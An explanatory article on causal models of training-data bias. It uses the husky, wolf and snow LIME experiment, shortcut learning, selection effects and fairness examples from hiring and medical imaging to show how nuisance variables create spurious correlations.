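# Causal models of bias in training data: nuisance variables and the husky, wolf and snow example

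## What does it mean for a variable that should not matter to bias a training set?

A training set is the collection of examples from which a machine-learning program learns its task. It is biased when the right answer is correlated in those examples with a variable that should not matter. If most wolves in a set of photographs stand in snow and most dogs do not, a program can do well on that set by detecting snow. Statisticians and computer scientists describe this kind of bias with causal models, which show what influences what. They use the same models for programs that sort job applicants or medical images, where the variable that should not matter may be a person's sex or race.

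### Features, labels and training error

A classifier is a rule that assigns each input to a category. The input is a list of numbers called the observed features, X; for a photograph, these are its pixel values. The correct category is the label or target, Y, and the category the classifier assigns is the prediction, Ŷ.

The rule can be simple. *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, a machine learning textbook (Hardt and Recht, 2021), describes an early example, the Perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in 1957. It read an image of 20 by 20 pixels, multiplied each of the 400 values by a coefficient, added up the products, and used the sign of the sum to assign the image to one of two classes. The machine learned its coefficients from examples. Whenever it misclassified one, a small correction shifted the coefficients towards the right answer. Modern image classifiers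 stack many layers of such sums and have millions of coefficients, but they also learn by correction.

What the corrections aim at is a low average error. A loss function puts a cost on each prediction, for instance 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and training looks for a rule f that makes the average cost over the n labelled examples small:

training error = (1/n) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this is the share of training examples that the rule gets wrong. The formula contains only the features and the labels, so a rule that gives the right answer for a bad reason has the same training error as one that gives it for a good reason. This is why, as *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes, 2020) points out, an algorithm implicitly learns any bias in its sample and carries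 it into its predictions.

Developers want low training error because they want the model to make few errors on future cases. The usual argument that one leads to the other assumes that the training examples and future cases are drawn independently from the same distribution, meaning that each combination of features and label has the same probability in both.

### Variables that should not matter

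A nuisance variable, written S, affects the features but should not affect the prediction. The background of a photograph is the usual example. In *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, Puli (2021) notes that the background can predict which animal is in the picture, but that this relation does not always hold.

When S is a trait of a person, such as sex or race, it is called a protected attribute, a term from discrimination law. Britain's *Equality Act 2010* lists nine protected characteristics, including age, disability, race, religion or belief, and sex. Hardt and Recht explain that in the United States the protection applies to particular domains, such as credit, education, employment and housing. In the mathematics, S can stand for either the snow or the applicant's sex. The judgment that S should not matter has to come from the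 purpose of the task or from law and ethics, because training sets don't record which of their regularities are legitimate.

A nuisance variable biases a training set when it is correlated with the label. Two variables are correlated, in the broad sense, when a change in one tends to coincide with a change in the other. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal but arises from chance or from a third variable that influences both. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, illustrate this with the Moon. Its phase affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night, so the two are correlated. The correlation is spurious because lighting up the beach would not change the tide. But it is also reliable, so it would be useful to someone who only wanted to predict tides.

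That example shows why people who build classifiers often mean something else by "spurious correlation". Bell and Wang read 65 machine-learning papers on the subject and found very few that relied on a causal definition. *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022), a paper on removing such correlations, gives a typical alternative, defining a spurious correlation as a relationship between features and label that changes across settings such as time and place. The association between a nuisance variable S and the label Y usually fits both definitions. Neither causes the other, and because no direct mechanism links them, the association may vanish in other settings. If it does, the model is used on data unlike its training data, a difference called distribution shift.

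### Why a good test score can hide the bias

Developers test a classifier by setting aside part of the data at random, training on the rest, and measuring the error on the part the classifier has not seen. This can reveal that a classifier has merely memorised its examples, but not that the data collection was biased, because the random split puts the same bias on both sides. A background that accompanies the label in nine out of ten training photographs will do so in about nine out of ten test photographs too. Jones and Glocker (2025) point out in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* that even a perfect model, with no error on its training data or on test data from the same distribution, would reflect the bias of the dataset.

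In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a three-layer neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features could therefore be used to classify the pictures: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and position. The network did very well on a test set with the same arrangement, but such a test can't show which feature it used. When the researchers moved the shapes to other places, its performance fell to random guessing because it had learned position. Geirhos and colleagues call a rule a shortcut if it works on data like the training data but fails on data that differ systematically from it.

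The same thing happens in a popular dataset for training fake-news detectors, which Verma (2026) examined in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*. All 21,417 genuine articles come from one news agency, Reuters, and the 23,481 fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. The publisher is therefore a nuisance variable that correlates almost perfectly with the label. The agency's name appears in 99.2 per cent of the genuine articles and 0.04 per cent of the fake ones. After Verma deleted the name, the topic tags and the duplicate articles, a simple classifier based on word frequencies still got 99.1 per cent of the held-out articles right. Another classifier of the same kind kept most of its accuracy after Verma deleted the thousand words it relied on most. The classifiers could still use house style, which affects the whole vocabulary, so deleting a list of words would not have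 removed it.

Verma then tested classifiers trained on this collection on 1,267 political statements from a different one. Given a false statement and a true one, they rated the false one as more likely to be fake 54 to 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. None was as accurate as labelling every statement "real". The statements average 18 words and the articles about 400, so some of the decline may come from the change in format rather than the change in collection. On articles from the original collection about topics absent from the training articles, the simple classifier's performance declined much less. The decline was steeper for a larger neural network, which had beaten the simple classifier on the ordinary test.

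Testing a model on data from another source can reveal its reliance on a shortcut only if that data lacks the shortcut. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) examined question-answering models and found that the datasets earlier researchers had used as outside tests contained the same types of shortcut as the training data. A model's reliance on a shortcut could stay hidden, or even improve its score. Choosing a test that would reveal the bias requires some idea of how S and Y came to be associated.

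### Reading a causal graph

A causal graph is a diagram in which each variable is a point and each arrow runs from a cause to an effect. An arrow from one variable to another means that intervening on the first may change the second, but the graph doesn't specify by how much or by what formula. A missing arrow is a stronger claim, because it rules out a direct influence. From enough missing arrows, one can deduce which variables must be independent.

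Two variables are independent when learning the value of one gives no information about the other. They are conditionally independent given a third when this holds among cases that share the same value of the third. In symbols, A ⟂ B | C, which means

P(A | B, C) = P(A | C)

for every value of the three: to someone who already has C, B adds nothing about A. Looking only at cases with a given value of C is called conditioning on C. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, introduce causal graphs through three patterns of three variables, and larger graphs consist of the same patterns joined together.

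In a chain, one variable affects a second, which affects a third. For example, a failed alarm makes a person oversleep, and oversleeping makes them miss the train. Failed alarms and missed trains are dependent, because the person misses the train more often on mornings when the alarm fails. But among mornings when the person overslept, they missed the train equally often whether or not the alarm failed. Conditioning on the middle variable makes the first and third independent, even though the first is a cause of the third.

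In the common-cause pattern, arrows run from the middle variable to both others. Hardt and Recht give an invented population as an example. Half the people exercise, and none of them are overweight or have heart disease. Each person in the other half has a one-in-three chance of being overweight and, independently, a one-in-three chance of having heart disease. In a population of 180, 90 people do not exercise. Of those 90, 30 are overweight, 30 have heart disease, and 10 are in both groups.

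| Share with heart disease | Overweight | Not overweight |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10 of 30 (33%) | 20 of 150 (13%) |
| People who do not exercise | 10 of 30 (33%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |
| People who exercise | no such people | 0 of 90 (0%) |

In the population as a whole, heart disease is two and a half times as common among the overweight. Among people who do not exercise, weight makes no difference. The correlation in the first row exists because being overweight indicates that a person does not exercise, and it disappears once we know whether they exercise. Intervening to make everybody in this population overweight, without changing their exercise habits, would leave the rate of heart disease at one in six.

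Real cases are seldom this simple, and a causal graph that omits a common cause can lead to wrong conclusions. Ambuehl and colleagues discuss jogging as a common cause of fitness and weight loss. If it were the only one, fitness and weight loss would be independent among people who jog equally often. But cycling also affects both, so a graph that omits it will imply an independence that the data do not show.

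A common effect reverses the rule, because the two variables that send arrows into it are independent until somebody conditions on it. Ambuehl and colleagues give the example of a university that admits students either for their ability or because their parents donate. Suppose that 400 people apply, half of them able and half rich, and that the two traits are unrelated, so there are 100 applicants with each combination. The university rejects the 100 who are neither. Half of the 200 rich students it admits are able, as are all of the 100 other students it admits. Wealth is therefore negatively correlated with ability among the admitted students, although the two are unrelated among the applicants. Hardt and Recht note that the same effect occurs in hospitals. If either of two unrelated diseases is enough to bring a person in, the diseases will be negatively correlated among the patients.

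To see whether two variables in a longer graph are independent, we check every path between them, whichever way its arrows point. A path is blocked if we condition on the middle variable of a chain or on a common cause along it. It is also blocked at a common effect, unless we condition on that effect or on something it influences. If every path is blocked, the two variables are independent. In the graph A ← B → C ← D → E, for example, A and E are independent because the path is blocked at C, a common effect of B and D. Conditioning on C opens the path, and conditioning on B as well blocks it again.

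Either a common cause or selection can put a spurious correlation into a training set. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, gives a bird's characteristics as an example of a common cause. They determine both the environment the bird lives in and its label, so background and label are correlated in photographs. Selection can create a correlation between animal and background in an archive even if the two are unrelated in the wild, for example when a picture editor prefers photographs that show each animal where readers expect to see it.

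## What did the husky and wolf experiment do, and what did it show?

The best-known case of a classifier that learned the background was deliberate. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, a method for explaining the predictions of any classifier. To test whether its explanations help people notice a bad classifier, they needed one with a known flaw, so they trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, sled dogs that look much like wolves, on photographs chosen so that the snow was enough to tell them apart.

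### A classifier built to fail

Ribeiro and colleagues hand-picked the 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. In these pictures the snow (S) and the species (Y) determine each other, so a rule that only detects snow has a training error of zero.

The classifier had two parts. The first was the first layers of Inception, a neural network that Google had already trained to recognise objects. The researchers ran each photograph through the network up to its first max-pooling layer, which mostly registers edges, colours and textures in small patches. The second part was a logistic regression, which computes the same kind of sum as the Perceptron and converts it into a probability. Only the coefficients in this sum came from the 20 photographs.

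On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if the image had snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise. The animal's colour, position and pose made no difference. The paper describes this pattern without giving a count, and states that the fault was deliberate: "We trained this bad classifier intentionally".

### How LIME finds the regions behind a prediction

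LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It is model-agnostic because it needs only the classifier's outputs and ignores how the classifier works inside. It is local because it explains one prediction at a time. For a photograph, the procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the photograph into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies of it, and in each copy turn a random selection of patches grey.
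3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability it gives to the class in question, such as "wolf".
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
5. Fit a simple formula that predicts the recorded probabilities from the patches that each copy kept.

The formula has a coefficient for each patch, and the patches with the largest positive coefficients are the explanation. LIME displays these patches and greys out the rest of the picture.

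In symbols, let x be the original photograph and z an altered copy. A list of ones and zeros, z′, records which patches the copy kept, and f(z) is the classifier's probability for it. LIME looks for coefficients w that make this sum small:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − w · z′)²

The weight π(z) is exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D measures how far the copy is from the original and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. LIME also limits how many patches can have nonzero coefficients, because people couldn't follow an explanation with hundreds of parts.

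Suppose a photograph has only three patches (the animal, the snow and some trees), and the classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.9 whenever the snow is visible and 0 when it is greyed out. The formula fits every copy exactly if the snow has a coefficient of 0.9 and the animal and trees have 0, so LIME highlights the snow. Real classifiers respond less neatly. In the slides of a talk on the paper, Singh, Ribeiro and Guestrin (2016) used a picture with a dog and a guitar. Inception gave "Labrador" a probability of 0.21 for the original, and 0.92, 0.001 and 0.34 for three altered copies. Presumably the first copy had lost the guitar and the second had lost the dog.

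The paper describes some limits of LIME. LIME can only treat a patch as present or absent, so it can't explain a classifier that recognises old-fashioned photographs by a sepia tint over the whole picture. If a classifier's response is complicated even among close copies of the original image, there may be no simple formula that fits it.

### Ten photographs, shown twice

The experiment's subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions but no explanations. Eight predictions were correct. In the other two photographs, the classifier mistook a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf.

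The researchers asked the students whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they showed them the same photographs with LIME's explanations and repeated the questions. Three evaluators independently judged whether each student's answers mentioned snow, the background or something equivalent, and the majority decided.

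| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 (37%) | 3 of 27 (11%) |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 (44%) | 25 of 27 (93%) |

Many students were suspicious from the start, and twelve thought of the snow without any help, although they also speculated about other patterns. The two mistakes were a strong hint, and they would not have appeared in a test set with the same bias as the training photographs.

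At least 13 of the 27 students named the snow only after they had seen the explanations, which is hard to attribute to chance. But they had also looked at the pictures a second time, and people who are asked the same question again may think they missed something the first time. A control group that saw the pictures twice without explanations would have shown how many people change their minds anyway. *Two4Two* (2021), a paper on testing explanation methods, cites the study as an example of a human-subject study with no baseline comparison. The fall in trust is even harder to interpret, because the students judged only a bad classifier. Explanations that made people distrust every classifier would have produced the same result.

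### How the experiment became an accident

Many retellings leave out that the researchers introduced the flaw deliberately. The omission goes back at least to a talk Singh gave in July 2017. According to UCI Applied Innovation, part of the University of California, Irvine, where Singh taught, a student had built a classifier in a few hours that "seemed to work—at first" but was only recognising snow. The slides for Guestrin's (2022) Stanford lecture, *AI Ethics*, use the wolves to show that test accuracy is not enough. They don't mention that the flaw was deliberate, though Guestrin may have said so aloud.

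Other versions change the facts as well. In PNNL's *Decoding the “Black Box” of AI to Tackle National Security Concerns* (2021), an article from a US national laboratory, the program seems to work until scientists try it on new photographs, where it fails badly. This version has no snow, and the difference is that most of the huskies were indoors and most of the wolves outdoors. In Aveni's *Chihuahua or Muffin?*, a company blog post, the snow is behind the huskies, and the researchers discover the problem when they look more closely. FAU Erlangen-Nürnberg's *Explainable AI* (2025), a classroom sheet, also has the huskies in snow, with the wolves in a wood.

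Researchers also shorten the story, as when Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) write in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* that LIME showed an Inception model relied on snow to identify wolves. The model that relied on snow was the logistic regression, which the original researchers had deliberately trained to do so, using Inception's early features.

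*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* corrects one such retelling from 2017. The essay is about a similar story, in which a neural network trained to find tanks in army photographs learned to recognize the weather or the time of day instead. It collects versions of the story going back to 1992, finds that they contradict one another, and concludes that the events probably never happened. The husky experiment did happen, and readers can check retellings of it against the paper.

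The researchers deliberately chose the 20 training pictures so that snow separated the wolves from the huskies perfectly. The experiment therefore shows only that a classifier can learn to rely on such a background. If they had gathered the pictures without thinking about snow, the result would be evidence that ordinary data collection can produce this bias. Other evidence is needed to estimate how often that happens by accident.

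The same paper also describes a text classifier that picked up a bias by accident. It sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and got 94 per cent of held-out messages right. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which comes from the message header. The word appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier was right only 57 per cent of the time. Ribeiro and colleagues removed many such words and trained a second classifier. It did worse on the held-out messages, at 89 per cent, but better on the web pages, at 69 per cent. When users saw explanations of both classifiers, 89 per cent picked the better one. General distrust would not have helped them, because they had to choose between the two.

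### Repeating the experiment

van Busschbach (2023), in *Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME*, a bachelor's thesis at Utrecht University, repeated the technical half of the experiment without human subjects. The original photographs were not available, so van Busschbach collected new ones: ten of each animal for training and five of each for testing, again with snow only under the wolves. The logistic regression worked directly on the pixel values and got seven of the ten test pictures right.

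Van Busschbach then ran LIME on three pictures. For a wolf in snow and a husky in snow, it mostly highlighted snow. It also highlighted one of the wolf's legs, perhaps because the wolves in the training pictures were all brown and often had part of their body in that spot. For a husky without snow, it highlighted nothing. Turning patches grey can remove white but can't add any, so the classifier labelled every altered copy "husky", and LIME had no differences to explain. Van Busschbach recorded only each copy's label, and recording the probability might have revealed smaller changes.

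The explanations also changed slightly with a different random selection of patches, a different number of copies, or black in place of grey, although these details have nothing to do with the classifier. The snow was still recognisable each time, but van Busschbach concluded that LIME is too inconsistent to find subtler biases or to support serious decisions. Guestrin's lecture also lists "unstable" among the typical problems of explanation methods.

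A much larger study repeated the human half of the experiment, with the control groups that the original lacked. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) trained an Inception network on a similar set of huskies and wolves and recruited 242 people online. They measured whether people understood the classifier well enough to predict its answers, rather than asking whether they trusted it. In each of three sessions, a participant studied five photographs with the classifier's predictions and then guessed its predictions for seven new ones. The classifier was wrong about half the photographs, so recognising the animal did not help participants predict its answers.

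Most groups saw explanations while they studied, but not during the test. One group never saw any, and another saw a sham explanation that marked the visually striking parts of the picture, regardless of the classifier. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses for these two groups and for the three explanation methods that did significantly better than no explanation.

| Explanation | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
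|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7 | 66.2 | 62.9 |
| Sham | 53.3 | 61.0 | 61.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 68.7 | 75.3 | 78.0 |
| Occlusion | 71.0 | 75.7 | 78.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 77.6 | 85.7 | 84.1 |

This study gives better evidence than the original that explanations can expose a background shortcut. Each person was in only one group, so nobody answered both before and after seeing an explanation, and the sham explanations show that not just any highlighted picture would help. Colin and colleagues did not test LIME itself. The most similar method they tested was occlusion, which also covers parts of a picture and records how the prediction changes. Three other methods had no significant effect.

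However, none of the six methods helped when Colin and colleagues used photographs of two species of fox that an ordinary network often confused. They suggest that such methods show which part of an image the classifier relies on, but not which feature of that part. This is enough to identify a reliance on snow, but if an explanation highlights a fox's ear, the viewer still doesn't know whether the ear's shape or its width matters. Colin and colleagues also cite *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022), in which participants looked for the biases of a network trained on artificial images, and report that none of the explanations tested there helped.

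### When nobody knows what to look for

Snow is also an easy cue to suspect. Adebayo and colleagues tested what happens when the person examining a model doesn't know which cue it might be using. They added a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to X-rays and pictures of dogs, so that the cue was associated with one class. To confirm that a model relied on the cue, they added it to pictures that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as reliant if more than 85 per cent of its predictions switched to the cue's class.

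They then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 for "definitely not" to 5 for "definitely". Among people who had not heard about possible cues, the median rating for a model that relied on them was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation tested. The explanations raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the model. Among people who knew about the cues, only TCAV brought the median down to 2. TCAV measures how much a model depends on a concept that the user has to name in advance.

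Adebayo and colleagues also found that methods that highlight parts of a picture tended to mark the planted cue even when the model did not rely on it. They did not test LIME, but the result is a reason not to treat highlighted snow as proof that a classifier uses snow. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), by contrast, argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown spurious correlations. If somebody already suspects a cue, a more direct test is to add it to pictures that lack it, as Adebayo and colleagues did.

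## How is this kind of bias written as a causal model?

Del Barrio and colleagues describe two causal models of this bias, crediting both to a 2019 paper by Serrurier and colleagues. In the first, the nuisance variable S distorts the features, as in the husky and wolf photographs, where the labels were right but the pictures were misleading. In the second, S distorts the label. This may happen in a company's hiring records, where the applications are accurate but past managers judged them unfairly.

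### Distorted features

The model for the photographs starts from the fair attributes, X*, on which the label really depends and which nobody observes. For a wolf, these would be the bodily traits that distinguish it from a husky. The classifier receives only X, a biased version of X*: the pixels show the animal from one angle and in one light, together with whatever is behind it. The written description corresponds to this graph:

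S → X ← X* → Y

No arrow runs from S to Y, because snow doesn't affect whether an animal is a husky or a wolf. Somebody who could observe X* would learn nothing more about the species from the snow, but a classifier that has only X may learn something from it.

The slides *(Deep) Machine Learning Algorithms Bias & Explainability Challenges for Regulation* (Loubes and Risser, 2021) describe a collection of 27,000 satellite images, some with a blue tint that makes it harder for a program to tell roads from rivers. The tint changes the pixels but not what is on the ground.

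The arrow from X* to Y suits some tasks better than others. Whether a borrower repays a loan depends on attributes like income and spending, so the attributes cause the label. An animal's species determines its traits, so the arrow should run from Y to X*. Machine-learning researchers call the loan task causal and the animal task anti-causal. Reversing the arrow does not change the independences in this graph. It turns a common-cause pattern (X ← X* → Y) into a chain (Y → X* → X), and in both patterns X and Y become independent once X* is known. The direction can matter when the graph has more arrows.

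del Barrio and colleagues use the wolves as their example of this model, but they also assume that S is observed. Loubes, who is one of them, points out in the slides with Risser that the snow is a hidden variable, because the database doesn't record it. If every photograph carried a note saying "snow" or "no snow", a developer could compare the classifier's error rates with and without it. Without such notes, somebody first has to discover that snow matters. Loubes and Risser propose explanation methods for that job, which is the use that Ribeiro and colleagues had in mind for LIME.

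### Distorted labels

In the model for the hiring records, the features are sound. They lead to a fair score, Y*, which nobody observes. What the records contain is Y, the result after custom or prejudice has altered the score. One way to draw this is:

X → Y* → Y ← S

Suppose 100 men and 100 women applied for a job, and half of each group deserved it. The managers hired all 50 deserving men but only 30 of the 50 deserving women. The fair score is unrelated to sex, but the recorded label is correlated with it, because the managers hired 50 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women.

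Ordinary testing would now favour the wrong program. A program that identified every deserving applicant would differ from the records on the 20 women whom the managers turned away, so its measured error would be 10 per cent, while one that copied the managers exactly would have a measured error of zero. Distorted features don't cause this problem, because the labels are still right. If the test set contains a husky in snow and the classifier calls it a wolf, the answer won't match the label and will count as an error.

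*Debiasing Machine Learning Models by Using Weakly Supervised Learning* (2024) treats a simple form of the distortion, in which the bias is a term added to the score. The paper is about scores that an existing model has produced, for instance to grant credit or admit students to a university:

observed score(x) = unbiased score(x) + bias(x)

Both terms on the right depend on the same features x, so records of features and scores determine only their sum. An applicant's score of 60 could be a fair 60, or a fair 70 with 10 points taken off, and more records of the same kind would not show which it is.

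Real datasets can have both faults. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) uses separate functions for how people's attributes and outcomes are collected and measured, so either or both can be biased. It also adds a later stage, in which a rule turns predictions into decisions. In the simplest case, everyone whose prediction exceeds a fixed threshold gets the loan or job. If officials apply the predictions differently to different groups, the decisions can be biased even if the predictions are not.

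del Barrio and colleagues attach a different fairness requirement to each model: that the prediction be independent of S when the features are distorted, and independent of S given the true label when the label is.

### How snow becomes tied to wolves

The graph for distorted features is incomplete as a model of the wolf photographs. Its only path between S and Y is blocked, because it runs through X, a common effect of the two. With no other arrows, snow would be equally common behind wolves and huskies. But Gordaliza Pastor notes in *Fair Learning*, a doctoral thesis that includes the review as a chapter, that neither X nor Y is independent of S. Something else must therefore connect the snow to the species.

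The animal and the snow can be correlated because they share a common cause, such as the region where the photographs were taken. Suppose a collection has 100 photographs from the north, 80 of them of wolves, and 100 from the south, 20 of them of wolves. Snow appears in 90 per cent of the northern photographs and 10 per cent of the southern ones, whichever animal they show.

| Photographs with snow | Wolves | Huskies |
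|---|---|---|
| North | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| South | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Both regions | 74 of 100 (74%) | 26 of 100 (26%) |

Snow gives a good deal of information about the species across the whole collection, but none within each region. A developer who knew the region of every photograph could remove the association by comparing only photographs from the same region.

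The species can also affect the background directly. People keep huskies as pets and photograph them indoors, but very few people keep wolves. The arrow then runs from Y to S, and comparing photographs from the same region would not remove the association. By a strictly causal definition, this correlation would not be spurious, since one variable causes the other. The background is still a nuisance variable, because moving a husky outdoors does not change its species.

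Selection needs no connection in nature at all. Let T = 1 mark the photographs that enter the dataset. The mix of backgrounds and species among them is

P(S, Y | T = 1) = P(T = 1 | S, Y) × P(S, Y) / P(T = 1)

so a selection rule that depends on the combination of S and Y can create an association even if P(S, Y) contains none. Take an archive with 1,000 photographs of each combination: wolves with and without snow, and huskies with and without snow. A picture editor keeps 95 per cent of the wolves in snow and of the huskies without it, but only 5 per cent of the other two kinds. The dataset then has 1,000 wolves, 950 of them in snow, and 1,000 huskies, 50 of them in snow. Ribeiro and colleagues' hand-picked photographs are an extreme case of this rule.

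Finally, S can influence the label. If the animals are small and blurred, a person labelling the photographs may write "wolf" whenever there is snow. This is the distorted-label model again, with Y* as the real species. In the fake-news collection that Verma examined, the label depends only on the publisher.

Each of these associations depends on circumstances that can change. The regional one may weaken in photographs from another country, the editor's disappears if somebody uses the whole archive, and the labeller's disappears if an expert relabels the pictures. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive Modeling in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, trace spurious correlations to such changes in the relationship between the label and a nuisance variable. In the simplest case, P(S | Y), the frequency of snow for each species, differs between two settings, while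 P(X | S, Y), how a given animal looks against a given background, stays the same.

### The size of the association

In the example of the two regions, snow appears in 74 per cent of wolf pictures and 26 per cent of husky pictures. This gap of 48 percentage points is the product of two differences. The share of pictures from the north is 60 points higher for wolves, and snow is 80 points more common in the north than in the south, so the gap is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. A common cause therefore creates a strong association only if it is strongly connected to both variables.

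*Dissecting Causal Biases* (Binkytė, Zhioua and Turki, 2023) derives formulas for the bias that different causal structures produce in measurements of discrimination, both for yes-or-no variables and for linear relationships. In one invented example, people suspect an automated system that selects job candidates of favouring a political belief. Wealth is a common cause of political belief and selection. Richer candidates are more often conservative, and they are more often selected because they could afford better universities and training. Comparing the selection rates of conservatives and liberals would therefore suggest discrimination even if the system ignored politics.

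For linear relationships, Binkytė and colleagues use a rule that goes back to Wright in 1921. Every variable is scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and each arrow has a coefficient, which is how much the effect changes when the cause rises by one unit. Each path between two variables contributes the product of its coefficients, and the correlation is the sum of these products, leaving out paths that pass through a common effect. If wealth has a coefficient of 0.5 on both conservatism and selection, the path through wealth contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Any direct effect of political belief would be added to this.

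They also use a standard formula for the slope that remains when a third variable W is held constant. Writing σ for the correlation between two of the rescaled variables, the slope of Y on S is

(σ(S,Y) − σ(Y,W) × σ(S,W)) / (1 − σ(S,W)²)

Together, these rules give the size of the association in three simple cases where neither S nor Y affects the other. In the table, a is the coefficient on the arrow between S and the third variable, and b is the coefficient on the arrow between Y and that variable.

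| Source of the association | Slope of Y on S | If a = b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A common cause that nobody takes into account | ab | 0.25 |
| Selection of cases with the same value of a common effect | −ab / (1 − a²) | −0.33 |
| A common cause taken into account through a measurement that has correlation r with it | ab(1 − r²) / (1 − a²r²) | 0.11 if r = 0.8 |

The last row matters in practice because developers seldom know a common cause exactly. They may have a postcode instead of a person's wealth, or a country instead of the climate where a photograph was taken. Even with a correlation of 0.8 between the measurement and the common cause, 43 per cent of the original slope remains after the correction.

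In the row for selection, S and Y contribute separately to a common effect, as wealth and ability did in the university's admissions. The row doesn't apply to the picture editor, who prefers certain combinations of S and Y, so the calculation there has to start from the editor's rule.

### Three mechanisms in medical images

A disease classifier can have the same problems, with the patient's group as S. Jones and Glocker use a causal graph condensed from a 2024 paper by Jones and colleagues. In this graph, the dataset label Y is a possibly inaccurate record of the underlying disease, which corresponds to Y* above and which nobody observes directly. They divide the information in the image into two parts, written here as X_D and X_S. X_D consists of the structures that the disease causes, such as a shadow on the lung, and X_S consists of features that carry information about the patient's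 group.

They call a dataset unbiased if X_S gives no further information about the label to someone who already has X_D:

P(Y | X_D, X_S) = P(Y | X_D)

They identify three mechanisms that can break this equation.

A prevalence disparity is a difference in how common a disease is in each group. In the paper's example, unequal access to healthcare makes a disease more common among patients of one race. Features that reveal race then help to predict the disease, but only when its visible signs are ambiguous. The common cause, the sofa and the picture editor all produce this kind of disparity in the photographs, because each makes one species more common among the pictures with snow.

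In an annotation disparity, the labels are made differently for different groups. Jones and Glocker imagine a language model that extracts diagnoses from radiologists' written reports less accurately in some languages than in others. The group then affects the label directly, not only through the disease, so knowing the group would help predict the label even if the image showed the disease perfectly. The labeller who writes "wolf" for every animal in snow also creates an annotation disparity.

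A presentation disparity is a difference in how the same disease looks. In their example, hospitals in different places have different policies on when to refer patients for an ultrasound, so some patients are scanned at an earlier stage than others. Suppose two clinics each scan 100 sick and 100 healthy people, and the disease leaves a faint mark early on and a large one later.

| People with a faint mark | Clinic that scans early | Clinic that scans late |
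|---|---|---|
| Sick | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Healthy | 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Share who are sick | 60 of 70 (86%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |

The disease is equally common at both clinics, so S and Y are independent. But the same faint mark is much stronger evidence of disease at the clinic that scans early. The mark is a common effect of the disease and the clinic's policy, and looking only at people who have it opens the path between them. Using S can therefore improve a classifier's predictions even though S and Y are uncorrelated in the dataset.

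This is also the closest match to the graph S → X ← X* → Y, in which the nuisance variable changes how the target appears. The wolf photographs only partly fit this graph. Snow may hide an animal's feet or change the exposure, but it was so useful to the classifier because it appeared with one species and not the other, which is a prevalence disparity.

The graph alone doesn't show which of its paths are unfair, so Jones and Glocker leave that to an expert in the subject, who decides for each path whether the model should keep the information that travels along it. In their view, the fairest model is the one that would classify best on a dataset without the unfair paths, even if no such dataset exists. In the husky and wolf example, that would be a dataset in which snow is equally common behind both animals.

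### When the features do not reveal the group

A classifier can respond to S only as far as X reveals it. Jones and Glocker express this by splitting the probability of the label according to the group:

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, S = s) × P(S = s | X)

The sum runs over the groups s. If the image makes the group obvious, P(S = s | X) is close to 1 for one group and close to 0 for the rest, and a model can learn a separate rule for each group. If the image contains no information about the group, the model averages the groups' rules with the same weights for every patient.

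Jones and Glocker tested how well trained classifiers could recognise a patient's group from medical images, across eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random member of one group than to a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. For a patient's sex, the AUC was 0.98 or higher in two collections of chest X-rays, but only 0.64 in photographs of the back of the eye.

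In each training set, they then created an annotation disparity by relabelling a random quarter of the sick patients in one group as healthy. They trained ten disease classifiers on these labels and ten on the original ones, and tested them all on data with the original labels. Where the AUC for recognising the group was below 0.9, the false labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. The wrong labels were a small share of the whole, and the model could still learn the correct rule from the other group. As the groups became easier to tell apart, accuracy fell further for the group with the false labels, while the other group was mostly unaffected.

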